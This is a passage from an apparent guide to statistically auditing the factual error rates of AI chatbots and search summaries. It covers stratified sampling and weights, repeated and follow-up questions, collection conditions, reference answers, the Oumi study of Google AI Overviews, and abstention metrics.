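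| Flagged | Unflagged | Dangerous answers expected in sample | Standard error (true rate 0.10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 1.0 | 0.10 points |
| 310 | 690 | 5.1 | 0.06 |
| 600 | 400 | 9.7 | 0.07 |
| 900 | 100 | 14.4 | 0.14 |

The top row uses proportional allocation, and the second is close to Neyman allocation. Moderate oversampling finds several times as many dangerous answers and also improves the estimate. But without weights, the sample of 600 and 400 would give an estimated rate of 0.97%, almost ten times too high.

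The sample in the bottom row finds more dangerous answers than the others but gives the worst estimate of how common they are, because each unflagged question in it represents 95,000 answers. About 98% of the time, none of the 100 unflagged questions has a dangerous answer, and the estimate comes out near 0.08%. About 2% of the time, one does, which adds 0.95 percentage points to the estimate. In the usual case, the standard error calculated from the sample would be only about 0.02 percentage points, so the auditor would get no warning that the estimate is unstable.

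Pinterest uses this kind of sampling to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily draw in which an item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score. An AI model then judges each sampled item without using the score, and weights correct the estimate for the oversampling. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as in a draw based on views alone.

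In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the draw on the highest-scoring items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the original score. When they made the score less accurate, the estimates remained almost unbiased but the intervals widened by up to 63%. A poor risk score therefore wastes effort but doesn't invalidate the audit, as long as every item keeps some chance of selection.

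Dobi and colleagues monitor uneven weights with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. For the sample of 900 and 100, it gives 111. This figure serves as a warning about uneven weights. It ignores how the errors are distributed, so it differs from the number of random questions that would give the same precision, which is about 510 here.

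Weighting questions individually is more fragile than grouping them into a few strata. Liu and colleagues first tried individual weights based on a smaller model's uncertainty, but this did no better than simple random sampling on all four benchmarks. The smaller model sometimes had low uncertainty on questions that were hard for the larger one, and those questions received huge weights. Strata limit this problem because every question in a stratum has the same weight.

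### Repeated questions

Many users ask the same thing in slightly different words. If the target population is all of Marlow's answers, a question that 10,000 people ask should count 10,000 times, so the auditor should leave repeats in the frame. Removing them changes the population to distinct questions. Suppose 600,000 of Marlow's million news questions are repeats of 1,000 popular ones, and the other 400,000 are all different. Marlow gets the popular questions wrong 15% of the time and the others wrong 40% of the time. Its error rate for news is then 25% with the repeats and about 40% without them.

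*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) removed duplicates from a collection of real Bing searches, then drew 500 queries at random to preserve the natural distribution of what users want to know. This method preserves the variety of topics, but a popular query is no more likely to be drawn than an obscure one.

Repeated queries in a sample can change one measure and barely affect another. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, made 55,393 searches over 40 days using trending queries, only 32,608 of which were distinct. Reweighting the data so that each distinct query counted once raised the share of searches that produced an AI summary from 13.7% to 16.0%, but barely changed the share of claims that the cited pages supported (89.0% against 89.1%). When the same query produced a summary on two successive occasions on different days, the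 text was identical only 0.06% of the time, so a repeated question almost always yields a new answer to check.

Grouping near-duplicate questions before the draw saves work, because fact-checkers can research one reference answer for the whole group, as long as the correct answer did not change while those questions were being asked. The auditor also needs the groups to calculate the confidence interval. Answers to near-identical questions tend to be wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of answers to unrelated questions (a form of design effect).

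### Follow-up questions

Sampling only opening questions makes the audit simpler, but the error rate then describes only opening questions. To cover follow-ups, the auditor has to draw messages from any point in a conversation and keep everything that came before them, because a follow-up such as "And for a child?" makes no sense without the earlier question.

How the questions are drawn also affects the weights. For one of its samples, OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* drew about 1.1 million conversations and then one message from each. This method gives a message in a long conversation a smaller chance of selection than one that stands alone. Suppose Marlow's month has 4 million conversations of one question each, with an error rate of 5%, and 1.5 million of four questions each, with an error rate of 8.8%. Drawing one question from each sampled conversation gives an unweighted error rate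 of 6.0%. Counting each question from the longer conversations four times gives the true rate of 7.3%.

### Several languages

Languages make natural strata because error rates can differ sharply between them, as they did for Hindi in the BBC news test. If 5% of Marlow's questions are in one language and 15% of those answers are wrong, a proportional sample of 1,000 contains only 50 questions in that language, and the margin for its error rate is about 10 points. Drawing 200 questions in that language instead halves the margin. The auditor then has to weight the results by language to estimate the overall rate, as with any oversampled group.

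An auditor can translate one set of questions into every language or sample the questions that speakers of each language ask. The study of Baidu and Google machine-translated its English queries into Chinese, and a native speaker checked 100 of the pairs. Translation keeps the questions the same, so it suits comparisons between languages or products. It doesn't show how often Chinese users get wrong answers, because they may ask about different things. To estimate that rate, the auditor needs a sampling frame of questions that users asked in Chinese.

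The second approach takes more organisation. The European Broadcasting Union coordinated *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed four assistants in 14 languages. A combined rate from such a study describes users as a whole only if each language is weighted by its share of use.

### Spreading the sample over days

An audit that collects all its answers on one day measures only that day's error rate. Suppose Marlow's error rate is 6.5% on 27 days of June and 14.5% on three days around an election, and each day has the same number of questions. An auditor who picks one day at random has a 90% chance of picking a day with a 6.5% rate and a 10% chance of picking one with a 14.5% rate. Neither is the monthly rate of 7.3%, and drawing more questions from the same day would not correct the difference. Drawing 33 or 34 questions from each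 day covers both periods.

If the frame is a log, the auditor can get much the same spread by sorting it by time and taking every 10,000th entry from a random starting point. *Sample survey theory and methods* traces this technique, systematic sampling, to a 1912 study of the town of Reading in which the statistician Arthur Bowley sampled from a list of houses. Systematic sampling works badly if the interval matches a regular pattern in the log, such as an automated query that arrives at the same point in every cycle.

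### What to fix before the draw

An auditor who makes choices after seeing answers can steer the result without intending to. If someone ran 20 honest audits of Marlow, each with 1,000 random questions, and published only the worst, the reported rate would average about 8.8%. Dropping awkward questions or redrawing strata can have a similar effect. Before the draw, the auditor should therefore publish a plan that fixes the system, population, unit, rule for correctness and period, and also states:

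- the frame and its known gaps;
- the rules for excluding questions and for replacing unusable ones;
- the strata, their sizes and the number of questions from each, or the formula for individual chances;
- how to count abstentions;
- the estimator, its weights and the subgroups that will have their own rates;
- any pilot results, and what the auditor changed because of them.

Recent guidance on AI experiments supports several of these items. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a public or timestamped plan with criteria for selecting and excluding tasks. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also asks researchers to disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried, which version of an AI grader they will use, and what they will do if the grader refuses to judge.

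Outsiders must be able to check the date of the plan. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered their datasets, settings and exclusion rules on a public site on 25 March 2026, before the models they would test existed. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) includes a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But the researchers acknowledge that only their private repository records when they froze the plan, so an outsider cannot confirm that it came before the results.

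Publishing the questions in advance would let the provider prepare for them. The auditor can instead publish a hash of the frame and release the questions after collecting the answers, leaving out any that contain private information. An auditor who chooses the starting number for the random-number generator could also try several and keep the sample that looks most damaging. To guard against this, the auditor can announce that the starting number will come from a future public event, such as a named lottery draw, and publish the code that turns that number into a sample.

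## Collecting the answers that users receive

An auditor who holds a log of Marlow's answers can read what users received. Most outsiders have only a list of questions, so they have to ask the system each question again. The new answers represent the old ones only if the auditor asks under the same conditions as users.

### Why one question brings different answers

Suppose 80% of Marlow's answers go to free accounts and 20% to paid accounts, which run on a stronger model. The error rates are 8% for free accounts and 4.5% for paid ones, so the overall rate is 7.3%. An auditor with a single paid account would report about 4.5%, however many questions they asked. If the log shows which kind of account each user had, the auditor can ask each question from the same kind of account. Otherwise, they can assign questions to account types at random, in proportion to published usage figures. The same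 applies to other settings that change the answers, such as web search and memory of earlier chats.

A user's location may matter little within one country. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared searches about baby care and pregnancy that appeared to come from five US cities, and found no significant difference among the cities in how often an AI summary appeared or in what it contained. That result may not hold for questions with local answers, such as those about a tax that varies by state.

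Whether a system produces an answer to check can depend on the language of the query. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Google produced AI summaries for about 97% of queries in both Chinese and English, while Baidu did so for 82% of the Chinese queries and 4% of the English ones. Language may also affect which sources a system relies on. Stanford HAI reports that nine of the ten most-cited websites in the BBC news test were mainly in English, although the test covered five other languages as well.

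Small changes in wording matter too. Xu and colleagues found that Google showed an AI summary for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports a similar pattern for March 2025, with summaries more common for longer searches and full sentences. An auditor who rewrites users' keywords as questions will collect answers that many users never saw. If the rule for correctness covers sources, the device can also matter, because a phone may hide them until the user expands the summary.

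Unannounced updates also make even a named model a moving target, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out.

Finally, the same question can get different answers, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which repeats easy questions many times. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model was right every time on just over 92% of the groups of questions. When one correct answer in several attempts was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. The error rate, in the sense used for Marlow, is the average over all askings, so it lies between the rates that these two scoring methods would give.

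### Website, programming interface or copy

Asking questions through an API is cheaper and easier to repeat than using a website, but providers can fairly object that their users don't get those answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, faced this objection in August 2026. Since February, its reporters had used APIs to ask ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutrally worded questions about false claims, shortly before publishing fact checks on the same claims. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Full Fact did not say how many answers were correct, so the trial gives no error rate.

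OpenAI replied that the trial had not tested the typical consumer version of ChatGPT, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, and some models in the trial had corrected themselves by citing those fact checks. Google's test therefore differed from Full Fact's in both the access route and the date, and it cannot show what visitors to the Gemini website would have read while a false claim was spreading.

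Wang and colleagues ranked seven systems by their API scores and again by their website scores, and the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.52. An API audit may therefore get the order of the products wrong as well as their error rates.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests building a copy of the chatbot from the same underlying model when auditors cannot automate their questions and typing them by hand is impractical. This is most reasonable when the provider has named the model and adds no separate filters. Even then, the auditors have measured only the copy, so to apply the result to the product, they need to put at least a small random sample of the same questions to the real chatbot and compare the two error rates.

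### What to record

Wang and colleagues asked every question in a new chat with a clean browser, turned off memory and chat history, spread repeats over several accounts, and sent matching website and API requests within seconds of each other. These controls suit a comparison between the website and the API, but an error rate measured this way may not apply to the many users who have memory turned on and a long chat history. An auditor who tests only clean accounts should state that condition when describing the population.

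For every attempt, including failed ones, the auditor should record:

- the product, the route (website, app or API) and the model name on display;
- the type of account, and the state of memory, history, web search and other tools;
- the device, location and language settings;
- the exact question and any earlier messages in the conversation;
- the date and time;
- the full answer as the user would see it, with its links and copies of the cited pages;
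- the outcome (an answer, a refusal, no answer shown, or a technical failure) and the number of attempts.

The last item separates refusals from connection failures, which are easy to confuse. If Marlow declines to answer, the user receives a reply, and the auditor has to score it as an abstention. A failure in the auditor's own connection loses an answer that might have reached a user and been good.

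### The Oumi study of Google's AI Overviews

A widely reported study shows how much lost answers matter. In April 2026 The New York Times published an error rate for AI Overviews, Google's AI search summaries. The newspaper had commissioned the measurement from Oumi, a start-up that makes tools for building AI models. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, The Star's reprint of the article, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google had upgraded from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February.

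The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with reference answers. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the procedure. Software ran each search, tried again if no overview appeared, and saved the overview and the passages it cited. GPT-5 compared the overview with the reference answer, and Oumi's own AI model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if it added something false. The error rate could have been higher under Marlow's rule, which counts any false statement.

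Webb's figures also show that Oumi assessed only 1,609 of the 4,326 questions in the February run:

| February 2026 | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Wrong | 137 | 9% |

Webb gives no such count for October. The two runs may have lost different questions, so some of the rise from 85% to 91% could reflect which overviews Oumi collected. For a fairer comparison, Webb reports results for the 158 questions where both runs produced a usable overview. The share of correct answers on those questions rose from 89% to 94%.

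That is a net gain of about eight questions, and whether it is statistically significant depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If eight wrong answers became right and none became wrong, chance would be unlikely to explain the gain. If 16 became right and eight became wrong, a gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the two versions were equally accurate. Webb does not publish the split, so the improvement is plausible but not established.

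The newspaper also reported that 37% of correct answers in October and 56% in February were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked pages did not fully support them. Webb's comparison of 158 questions gives the same two percentages, but as shares of all the overviews, including wrong ones. As shares of the correct overviews, they would be about 42% and 60%. Support got worse by either measure, although this conclusion appears to rest on 158 questions rather than thousands.

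Oumi also checked its graders by hand on a small sample. Webb's one detailed example covers 25 accurate overviews, on which HallOumi made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negatives. HallOumi judged support, so this check does not measure how often GPT-5 misjudged correctness, which the 91% figure depends on.

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect reference answers and that its questions do not reflect what people search for. Google preferred its own fact-checked version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3%.

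The reply addresses only part of one objection. A difference of three percentage points is small beside an accuracy of 91%, but it is a third of an error rate of 9%. Both versions also use the same kind of question, so their agreement is not evidence that either resembles ordinary searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives a reason to expect the questions to differ from ordinary searches. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, which makes them harder than most, and intended them for models without web access. Web access might make the questions easier for Google than for those models, but SimpleQA results alone can't show which effect is larger.

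### Treating lost answers as non-response

Lost answers bias an error rate in the same way as a gap in the sampling frame does. Survey researchers face a similar problem when people in their sample do not reply.

An auditor who knows nothing about the missing answers can still calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates. In February, Oumi had no assessments for 2,717 of the 4,326 questions. If all 2,717 answers were correct, the error rate would be 137 / 4,326, or about 3%. If all were wrong, it would be 2,854 / 4,326, or about 66%. The usual 95% confidence interval for 137 errors in 1,609 assessed answers is only about 7% to 10% because it ignores the missing answers.

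However, the range from 3% to 66% is too wide for the error rate of AI Overviews. According to Webb, questions dropped out either because no overview appeared or because the software could not find all the cited passages. A search without an overview gives the user no AI answer, so it falls outside the target population, much as an empty house falls outside a survey of residents. Only overviews that Google displayed and Oumi failed to assess count as non-response.

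Webb does not say how many questions dropped out for each reason. The next table shows how much those counts matter. Its rows are hypothetical, apart from the totals.

| Searches with no overview | Overviews shown but not assessed | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,717 | 3.2% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,717 | 4.1% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 717 | 5.9% | 36.7% |
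| 2,717 | 0 | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The upper limits are very unlikely, since they require every lost overview to be wrong. More realistically, the lost overviews may have been wrong somewhat more often than the others, perhaps because they relied on pages that were hard to read. If they were wrong twice as often, the overall error rate in the second row would be about 13%.

Oumi could have avoided some of this loss by reporting accuracy for every overview it captured and support for the smaller group. GPT-5 needed only the overview and the reference answer to judge whether an overview was correct. The cited passages mattered only for the separate check on support.

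When losses are unavoidable, the auditor can recover a random sample of the lost answers by hand. Suppose the auditor recovers 100 of the 1,717 lost overviews in the second row and finds 12 wrong. The estimated error rate for all 3,326 overviews is then (137 + 0.12 × 1,717) / 3,326, or 10.3%, with a margin of error of about three points. Without the sample, the auditor could only place the error rate within a range of more than 50 points.

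Retrying a search can also change what the audit measures. If Google shows an overview half the time for some question, software that tries up to four times will capture one in 94% of cases, so the audit will give such questions too much weight. This effect is probably small for AI Overviews. When Xu and colleagues repeated searches on different days, the presence or absence of an overview stayed the same about 96% of the time.

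### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The New York Times article combined the February result with Google's volume of more than 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The arithmetic is correct. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But the calculation assumes that:

1. every search produces an AI Overview;
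2. overviews for ordinary searches are wrong as often as those for SimpleQA questions;
3. the overviews that Oumi could not assess were wrong as often as the rest;
4. GPT-5 and the reference answers were right, or their mistakes cancelled out;
5. the error rate in February applies to the whole year.

Researchers have tested the first assumption, and their results vary greatly with the kind of search. The table keeps the error rate at 9% and changes only the share of searches that produce an overview.

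| Searches used to estimate the share | Share with an overview | Wrong overviews an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None (the headline's assumption) | 100% | 51 million |
| English queries in the Baidu and Google study | 97.0% | 50 million |
| Trending searches phrased as questions (Xu and colleagues) | 64.7% | 33 million |
| All trending searches (Xu and colleagues) | 13.7% | 7 million |

Trending searches are not a random sample of all Google searches, so 7 million is not a corrected figure. Still, many searches are just a few keywords or the name of a website, so it is implausible that 100% of searches show overviews. If 13.7% do, at least 12.8% of the overviews would have to be wrong for the total to reach 10 million an hour. The Decoder's claim of "millions" an hour is much safer, because at the same share of searches it would hold with an error rate as low as 2.6%.

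The headline also counts answers displayed, not people misled. Some users never read the overview, and others notice the mistake.

### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact followed its trial with a more systematic benchmark, in which it asks leading chatbots the same questions every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers the first ten weeks. Staff manually judged repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. One of their five criteria was consistency, which Full Fact defines as giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question.

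Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive questions. But Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also presented outdated information as current. Several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, so an answer could be right for a reader in England but wrong for one in Scotland.

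Collecting answers daily can reveal problems that a one-day audit would miss, such as how long a chatbot keeps giving an old benefit rate after the rate changes. The causes are harder to identify, because an answer that changes between Sunday and Monday may reflect a product update, a new web page or chance. Asking each question several times on both days helps to distinguish chance from the other two. If Sunday's answers are all wrong and Monday's are all right, something probably changed overnight. If both days produce a mix of right and wrong answers, chance is the more likely explanation.

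Nor can 22 chosen questions give an error rate for users' questions in general, however often anyone asks them.

### New questions or repeated ones

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running every test task several times. It notes that two systems can have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different ones each time. An auditor has to repeat questions to tell these systems apart. The value of repeats for estimating an average error rate depends on the variance.

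Suppose an auditor draws m questions at random from a large frame and asks each one k times. Question i has its own chance pᵢ of getting a wrong answer. Then

variance of the estimated error rate = (B + W / k) / m

Here B is the variance of pᵢ between questions, and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variation between repeated answers to the same question. The average of k answers to question i varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / k, which averages W / k across questions. Adding B gives the total variance for one question, and averaging over m independent questions divides that total by m. Asking more questions therefore reduces both parts of the variance, but repeating each question more times reduces only W / k.

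B and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall error rate. If a system's answers to the same question always get the same verdict, W is zero and repeating a question adds no information. If every question has the same chance of a wrong answer, B is zero and a repeat is as useful as a new question.

Real systems fall in between. Wang and colleagues found that two website answers to the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, on average. Two answers disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so W is half the disagreement rate of 5.2%, or 0.026. With p(1 − p) at 0.068, B is about 0.042 if Marlow is equally consistent.

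With these values, asking 1,000 questions once gives a standard error of 0.82 percentage points. Asking each question five times lowers it to 0.68, while asking 5,000 different questions once lowers it to 0.37. An auditor who treated the 5,000 repeated answers as independent would report a confidence interval a little over half as wide as it should be.

New questions usually take more work, however, because someone has to research a reference answer for each. Suppose this research takes 30 minutes per question, and collecting and checking each answer takes two. The table shows what an auditor could do with 16,000 minutes of work.

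| Times each question is asked | Questions | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 1.16 points |
| 3 | 444 | 1,332 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 320 | 3,200 | 1.18 |

Three askings are best here, though the gain over one is modest. In general, the best number is close to

k = √((W / B) × (cost of preparing a question / cost of one answer))

For Marlow, asking a question a second time is worthwhile only if preparing a question takes more than about 3.2 times as long as collecting and checking an answer. This is likely when a grader only has to look for one date or name, but less likely when an annotator has to check every statement in a long reply, because each repeat brings new text. If checking takes 15 minutes and preparation takes 30, the auditor should ask each question once and spend the time saved on new questions.

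## Deciding whether an answer is correct

In an audit, an answer is correct if it agrees with the reference answer, a statement of the right answer that a researcher writes before seeing the system's reply. Otherwise, a fluent reply can lead the researcher to the same mistaken web page that the system relied on. A reference answer needs a date because facts change, and it needs sources so that the provider can check it.

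Establishing the correct answer to a question can take a lot of work. For OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024), one annotator wrote each question and its answer, with a link to a supporting page. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer and added their own sources. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.

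The designers also made grading easier by requiring each question to have a single answer that would never change. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a similar rule for one of its tests, whose questions must ask about a permanent fact or specify a date. For the AA-Omniscience benchmark, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite or discard ambiguous questions. For example, the software changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

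An auditor with a random sample of users' questions can't rewrite or drop the awkward ones, because that changes the population being measured. Leaving out questions about facts that change, for instance, would remove Marlow's breaking-news questions and understate its error rate. The auditor has to take extra care with the reference answers instead.

A reference answer also can't cover everything a long reply might add. Marlow's rule applies to those additions too, so annotators have to research them after the system replies. The auditor should decide beforehand which sources annotators may use, and should not tell them which system wrote the reply.

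### True, supported, complete, current and safe

Audits often fail to distinguish five properties of a good answer. In the passport example, a user asks on 10 April what a passport costs (90 crowns, up from 80) and how long it takes (three weeks). Each reply in the table has the property in its row but lacks the one in the next row, except the last reply, which is safe to act on but not true.

| Property | Reply | What is wrong with it |
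|---|---|---|
| True | "90 crowns and three weeks", with a link to a page about driving licences | The linked page does not support it |
| Supported by the cited source | "90 crowns", with a link to the official fee page | It leaves out the waiting time |
| Complete | "80 crowns and three weeks", with a link to an official page from March | The fee is out of date |
| Current | "90 crowns and three weeks. Post your old passport with the form", to someone who flies in two weeks | The user would have no passport for the trip |
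| Safe to act on | "Allow 100 crowns and five weeks" | Both figures are false, though the user will have enough money and time |

Marlow's rule covers both whether an answer is true and whether it is current, because an old fee presented as today's fee is a false statement. The other three properties need separate scores. In Oumi's study of Google, so many correct overviews contained unsupported claims that requiring support as part of the rule would have greatly changed the headline figure. Safety is the hardest to judge because it depends on the user's situation and on how bad the consequences could be, so it needs a severity scale.

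### Five hard cases

If the passport fee rose at midnight and Marlow still gives the old fee the next morning, the answer is wrong, because the error rate describes what users receive, and this user will bring too little money. The reference answer should state the fee at the moment Marlow replied, so the auditor has to recheck changeable facts on the day of collection. Separately reporting the number of errors that involve very recent changes would show how much of the error rate comes from delay. If Marlow replies that the fee was 80 crowns in March and may have changed since, the answer counts as an abstention, because it contains nothing false but doesn't give the current fee.

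A question with a false premise, such as "Is a passport still 80 crowns?", needs a reference answer that identifies the mistake. A reply that corrects the premise is correct, and one that accepts it is wrong even if everything else in it is true. Benchmark rules may not suit such questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of SimpleQA, has its automated grader ignore any correction to the question that does not contradict the reference answer. This works when nearly all the premises are sound, but for a real user the correction may be the most useful part of the reply.

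For an ambiguous question, the reference answer should list every reading that a reasonable user might intend. One SimpleQA question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. The auditor should accept either distance, unless the reply gives the road distance and calls it the flying distance. A reply that only asks the user to clarify counts as an abstention, as in AA-Omniscience.

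Where experts disagree, the reference answer should set out the main positions and the evidence for each. A reply is wrong if it presents one disputed position as settled, and correct if it favours one but acknowledges the dispute. To stop a lone dissenter from making every question "disputed", the auditor can decide in advance whose views count, such as those of named professional bodies. Conflicting sources are a different problem. Wei and colleagues found that History.com and Wikipedia gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Only one date can be right, so the auditor should look for the service record, and accept either date only if no better source turns up. (Annotators who disagree about a verdict need a procedure of their own.)

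A true answer with a wrong citation still counts as true, but it fails the separate check for whether the source supports it. The exception is an answer that states what the source says, because that statement can itself be false. If Marlow writes "The Passport Office's website gives a fee of 90 crowns" and the website gives no fee, the sentence is false even if a passport does cost 90 crowns.

Hedges and approximate numbers cause trouble in all five cases. Haas and colleagues let a reply mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one, which the grader judges. A reply that never commits counts as not attempted, so a system gains nothing by listing guesses. They also gave many numeric reference answers an acceptable range, typically about 1% either side for medium-sized numbers and 5% for very large ones. For example, the reference answer for how many people served as UN Volunteers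 on certain missions in 2019 is 8,282. The range sensibly accepts "about 8,300", but it also accepts "exactly 8,333". An auditor who counts any false statement as an error should accept the first reply and reject the second.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 random SimpleQA questions. The automated grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Of these, 15 had been graded incorrectly, seven were incomplete, and six came from the third annotator misreading a source. The other 28 had a faulty question or reference answer, so the researchers estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was wrong. The true share could be higher, since this check misses any mistake that all three annotators made. The annotators may well have made some of the same mistakes, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

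Suppose a share r of the reference answers is wrong, and the system's true error rate is e on these questions as on the others. If the system never happens to match a wrong reference answer, the auditor counts all of those questions as errors, plus the real errors on the rest:

measured error rate = r + (1 − r) × e

The table shows the effect when 3% of the reference answers are wrong.

| True error rate | Measured error rate | Share of counted errors that are really correct answers |
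|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41.8% | 4% |
| 7.3% | 10.1% | 28% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 97% |

Faulty reference answers barely change the measured error rate of a weak system, but they account for most of the measured errors of a nearly perfect one. They also hide differences between good systems. True error rates of 1% and 2% become 4.0% and 4.9%, so a system that makes twice as many errors appears only slightly worse. Accuracy far above 97% on such a benchmark would be suspicious, because a system could reach it only by matching some of the faulty answers, which it might have learned in training or taken from the same mistaken web page.

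This problem already matters for search products. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as web search, but Google's AI Overviews had an error rate of 8.5% in Oumi's February test. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and the formula's assumptions held, the true error rate would be about 5.7%. Google's objection to the reference answers therefore has some merit, but it would not explain most of the errors.

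SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Most of the other 3,326 were removed for reasons other than being faulty.

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 |
| Too similar to another question | 431 |
| Relied on websites that restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 809 |
| Over-represented topic or type of answer | 637 |
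| Ambiguous, or sources conflicted | 145 |
| All the leading models used as a filter answered correctly | 73 |

Haas and colleagues also corrected some reference answers and links, though they do not say how many. When they checked the remaining 1,218 questions for conflicting sources, they removed 145, or 12%, which is four times OpenAI's estimate. Their test may have been stricter, but the way they chose questions probably contributed too. At several earlier steps they had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. This tends to raise the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

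These steps also weaken Oumi's reply to Google, in which Webb argued that Gemini models score about the same on both versions. That similarity is weak evidence that the faulty reference answers hardly matter, because it arose partly from cleaning that made the test easier and a final selection that then made it harder. Removing the conflicting questions and adding numeric ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. Dropping the 73 easy questions then lowered it to 55.6, close to the 55.1 it had scored on the original benchmark.

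An auditor can reduce grading errors caused by wrong reference answers by researching disputed ones again after grading. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong would bias the measured error rate downward, because corrections could only remove errors. The auditor should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked correct, because the system and the reference answer may share a mistake. The person rechecking should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which came from the system.

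### Abstentions and denominators

A system that says "I don't know" has not given a wrong answer, but it hasn't helped the user either. "I could not find the figure" is an abstention, while "No figure has been published" is an error if one has been published.

Published rates treat abstentions in several ways, and readers can easily confuse them. AA-Omniscience, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, sorts answers into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Jackson and colleagues define three measures, where N is the total number of questions:

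- accuracy = c / N
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so it leaves out every question the model answered correctly. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a news article from spring 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of about 86%. The model therefore answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly (86% of the 43% it didn't get right), though someone who saw only the hallucination rate might think it was 86%. The two figures come from slightly different settings of the model, but its net score of 20, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, gives the same result, since 57 − 20 = 37.

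The same arithmetic gives the shares for other models. Accuracy is (net score + hallucination rate) / (1 + hallucination rate), with both inputs written as fractions. The autumn row uses Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, both the highest of any model.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
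|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (spring 2026) | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (spring 2026) | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (autumn 2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gets a smaller share of questions wrong than Claude Opus 4.7 did, but its hallucination rate is higher, partly because it fails on so few questions. The comparison between seasons is rough because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy and revised faulty ones. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on the new set for that reason, so progress since spring is probably greater than the table shows.

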